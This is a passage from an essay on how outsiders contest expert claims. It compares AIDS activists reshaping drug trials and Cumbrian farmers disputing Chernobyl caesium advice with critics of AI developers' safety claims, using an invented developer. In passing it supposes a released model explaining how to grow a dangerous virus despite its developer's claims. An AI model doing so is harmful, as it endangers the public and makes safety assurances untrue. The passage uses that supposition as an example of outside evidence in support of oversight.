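| Offering experimental drugs mainly through trials | Desperate people joined, then cheated or dropped out | A "parallel track" gave some drugs to people who couldn't or wouldn't join a trial |
| Rejecting people with unusual lab results or past treatments | Trials couldn't fill their places | Support for broader entry rules |
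| Barring other medicines during a trial | Sick people had to choose which illness to treat | Support for allowing other medicines |
| Enrolling mostly white men | Black and Latino people were 42% of adult patients but 20% of trial subjects | Support for more varied groups |
| Comparing drugs with placebos and counting deaths | Some patients would die to prove a point | Some activists came to accept placebos in short trials |

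Martin Delaney, of the patient information group Project Inform, told specialists in 1988 that the strict policy on access was ruining the data it was supposed to protect. Patients bribed their way into trials, or mixed their pills with other people's so that nobody would get only the placebo. The entry rules also caused trouble. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible.

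The activists found allies among government statisticians. Susan Ellenberg picked up ACT UP's list of demands at a conference in 1989 and disagreed with much of it, but in places she thought, "You mean, we're not doing this?" She invited activists to join her working group. Another statistician, David Byar, argued that patients in a trial could take other medicines without undermining the results, as long as the new drug was assigned at random. Both groups would then contain similar numbers of people on those medicines, so the medicines would be unlikely to explain a difference in the results.

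Doctors had been having a similar argument for years. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clear answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which include the varied patients of ordinary practice. A fastidious trial can be quicker, but its answer may not apply to the patients doctors see. The activists backed the pragmatic side and helped it win. In October 1990 the New England Journal of Medicine published two articles calling for broader entry rules, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher. Byar said that colleagues told him they already knew all this, but that there was plenty of evidence "they weren't using it".

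The activists had great success in changing the rules for finding out whether drugs worked, but much less in showing on their own that any particular drug did. Project Inform tried in 1989 with Compound Q, a drug from a Chinese cucumber, giving it to 42 people in three cities without a placebo group. Two of them went into comas. The FDA investigated but let the study continue. Delaney reported cautiously hopeful results and admitted that getting answers took much longer than he had thought.

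### Why researchers had to listen

A trial fails if too few people join or if those who join don't follow the rules. The activists knew better than most researchers what patients would put up with, and they persuaded researchers that they spoke for those patients. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed the parallel track in June 1989. He had worried that it would draw patients away from the trials, but now said it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get patients to take part.

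Both sides wanted the trials to succeed, which made this leverage easier to use. A boycott would have hurt patients as well, because they needed to know which drugs worked. Researchers could therefore compromise on entry rules and get something valuable in return.

Activists eventually became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. They also sat on hospital review boards and took part in the FDA's advisory meetings on new drugs. Some officials welcomed them for practical reasons. Fauci said it helped to get a feel for "what would play in Peoria".

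### What it cost the activists

As some activists became experts, they grew apart from the others. Epstein, borrowing another researcher's terms, calls the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Some activists accused the experts of falling for the aura of science, and many resented that white men had the best access to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein saw little or no evidence that the experts had been fundamentally co-opted, but they came to trust controlled experiments more and alternative remedies less.

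It was also unclear whom the activists represented. Michelle Roland, who later went to medical school, said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Researchers who negotiated with a few dozen well-read people could easily have thought they had consulted people with AIDS in general.

Not every activist victory was obviously good for research. In 1990 a trial with 56 patients and no control group gave promising results for a combination of AZT and another drug, ddC. Epstein cites an estimate by the head of a club that distributed underground drugs that as many as 10,000 people may have been taking ddC from underground laboratories by late 1991. Some trial experts feared that patients would leave the larger study meant to show whether the combination worked. The patients reasonably answered that they might not live long enough to see its results.

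### Caesium on the Cumbrian hills

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. British scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On June 20 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely. It covered about 500 Cumbrian farms at first and about 150 after three months. Those 150 were still restricted when the sociologist Brian Wynne published his study of the case in 1992.

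Wynne explains the mistake in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. The scientists expected the caesium to wash into the soil and stick there, so that lambs would eat it once and then gradually lose it. Caesium does stick in alkaline clay, where researchers had measured it. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants took it up through their roots and the sheep kept eating it. Researchers had studied how far caesium sank into peat and how peat eroded, but not this chemistry. The mistake became clear only over the next two years. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government at the time.

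The farmers were not experts on soil chemistry, but they knew a great deal about sheep and grass. Scientists planned to fence sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition if penned in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned it for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but valley grass was so scarce that one farmer said the pasture would be "reduced to a desert in days".

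Bad advice cost the farmers money. Some held on to their lambs because scientists kept saying the contamination would soon fall. It didn't, and these farmers lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period.

The farmers had learned their trade from their parents and neighbors, and nobody had written it down. Wynne argues that scientists and officials, who were used to standard measurements and signed forms, didn't recognize this as knowledge. They also had little need to, because the farmers depended on the scientists' readings to sell lambs for slaughter. The farmers therefore lacked the leverage that patients had in the AIDS trials.

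### Where did the caesium come from?

Many farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nuclear site near the restricted area that had a serious fire in 1957. The scientists had a good test for this, because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137 and old caesium therefore contains relatively little of it. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts caesium-137 to one part caesium-134, while Sellafield's had about ten to one. For at least a year, scientists told the farmers that this "fingerprint" ruled out Sellafield as a source. They later admitted that only about half the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

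The farmers were therefore partly right, but they had no measurements of their own to prove it. They asked the agriculture ministry for readings taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. The ministry referred them to a document that covered only the period after the accident, and then to older readings from the coast.

Few farmers voiced their suspicions in public. Many had friends or relatives who worked at Sellafield, and they felt unable to argue with scientists on technical matters. In private they were often scathing, partly because they had watched the testing. One said that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed a radiation check and the tester retested them until only three failed. Retesting might have been sensible, since a jumping sheep is hard to measure, but it didn't fit the certainty of the official announcements.

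### Does Wynne claim too much?

Wynne's account became a model for other studies, but some readers thought it made too much of the farmers. The biologist Lewis Wolpert reviewed a book in which Wynne returned to the case, in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* (1996). He asked whether it was much more than "a typical local authority conflict" and why nobody had interviewed the scientists. Wynne's 1992 paper does mention interviews with ecologists, but it mostly quotes farmers, so the ministry's scientists hardly get to explain themselves. The book's editors replied in Times Higher Education's *Lessons at the sharp end* (1996) that scientists' understanding of the public mattered at least as much as the public's understanding of science.

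In *Accounting for expertise*, Durant (2008) makes a different objection. He argues that work like Wynne's replaces one gap between experts and the public with another, because it portrays ordinary people as able to reflect on their own position and experts as unable to. Wynne (2008) replies in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* that he never meant this as a difference in kind. In his view, people with little power have to think harder about where they stand, while scientists who speak for powerful institutions can avoid doing so.

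Wynne also denies that he romanticizes what laypeople know. He says critics such as Collins and Evans treat the dispute as one about who has expertise, when it is mainly about which questions matter. A scientist might ask how much caesium is in a lamb, while a farmer asks whether the farm will survive and whether to trust people who kept quiet about the 1957 fire. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case less useful as evidence that laypeople can correct experts. That evidence is good on penned sheep and valley grass, where the farmers had a lifetime of experience, but much weaker on radiation. Wynne himself notes that the farmers held two incompatible theories, that the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last and that they were too ignorant to know.

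### What a successful challenge needs

Outsiders seem to have the best chance when they have evidence of their own, can use the experts' language, control something the experts need, and can take their case to a body with the power to act. The activists had all four, while the farmers had little beyond some evidence. A parliamentary committee looked into the matter in 1988 and heard evidence from a local environmental group, but that was two years after the bad advice. Two cases can't show that every condition is necessary, but the conditions are a useful check on the position of people who contest AI companies' safety claims.

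Users of a released model can gather evidence that the developer doesn't have. If Larkspur, the invented developer, claims that its model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, one transcript of the model explaining it seriously undermines the claim. Thousands of users will also try things that no test team thought of. But each of them sees only their own conversations, so they can't tell how often the model fails. Larkspur can also change the model overnight, and then nobody may be able to repeat the result. The farmers didn't have this problem, because the caesium stayed in the peat. People who only read system cards have less to go on than users do, because all their evidence comes from the developer.

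Outsiders have the most success learning the experts' language. Developers publish their system cards online, and anyone can practice drawing out a released model's abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz and other independent readers have learned the vocabulary much as Harrington did, and probably have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. But Harrington could also learn from sympathetic researchers who were free to explain what was wrong with a trial, while an AI company employee who does the same may be breaking a contract. Knowing the jargon also doesn't enable a reader to judge the quality of Larkspur's unpublished virology questions.

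Most outside critics are weakest in leverage. A developer can finish a risk report without its readers' approval. It needs customers, but one cancelled subscription makes no difference, and millions of users are much harder to organize than a community that already had its own newspapers and meeting places. The nearest equivalent to an AIDS trial is a study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work. Larkspur would need volunteers for that, but almost any beginner would do, so no group of them could hold out for a better design. A chain of hospitals might do better by refusing to buy the model until Larkspur said how many tries the model had per question.

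AI developers often have less to gain by agreeing with their critics than drug companies had by agreeing with AIDS activists. The activists and the drug companies both wanted trials to fill up and drugs to reach patients, while people who dispute AI safety claims often want a delay, a stricter safeguard or an embarrassing disclosure.

Critics of AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH committees. In the United States the developer decides whether to release a model, so a critic can only publish an objection and hope that the company, a reporter or a lawmaker takes it up. British lawmakers took up the complaint about Google's missing model card, but they could only ask for answers. A government could create a modest forum by requiring developers to answer serious technical objections in writing and letting an official order a test to be repeated. Epstein's history suggests that the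 forum's members would gradually come to think more like the developers. The forum still seems worthwhile, provided that other critics stay outside it.

### Models nobody outside has used

The comparison is weakest for models that a developer hasn't released. Researchers needed AIDS patients to take drugs in trials before FDA approval, when the important decisions were still open. The farmers could at least see their own sheep. But an AI developer can test a model and use it inside the company without the public knowing that it exists. There are then no users to collect transcripts, no customers to threaten to leave, and often no system card to read. Only staff and any evaluators the company invites can contest a claim about such a model from direct knowledge.

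Other people can still argue about the rules in advance, as the activists did when they pressed for a say in what future trials would study. They could push Larkspur to say, before it trains its next model, how it will run the virology test and what score would trigger stronger safeguards. When the system card came out, anyone could compare it with that commitment, although they would still have to take Larkspur's word for the score.
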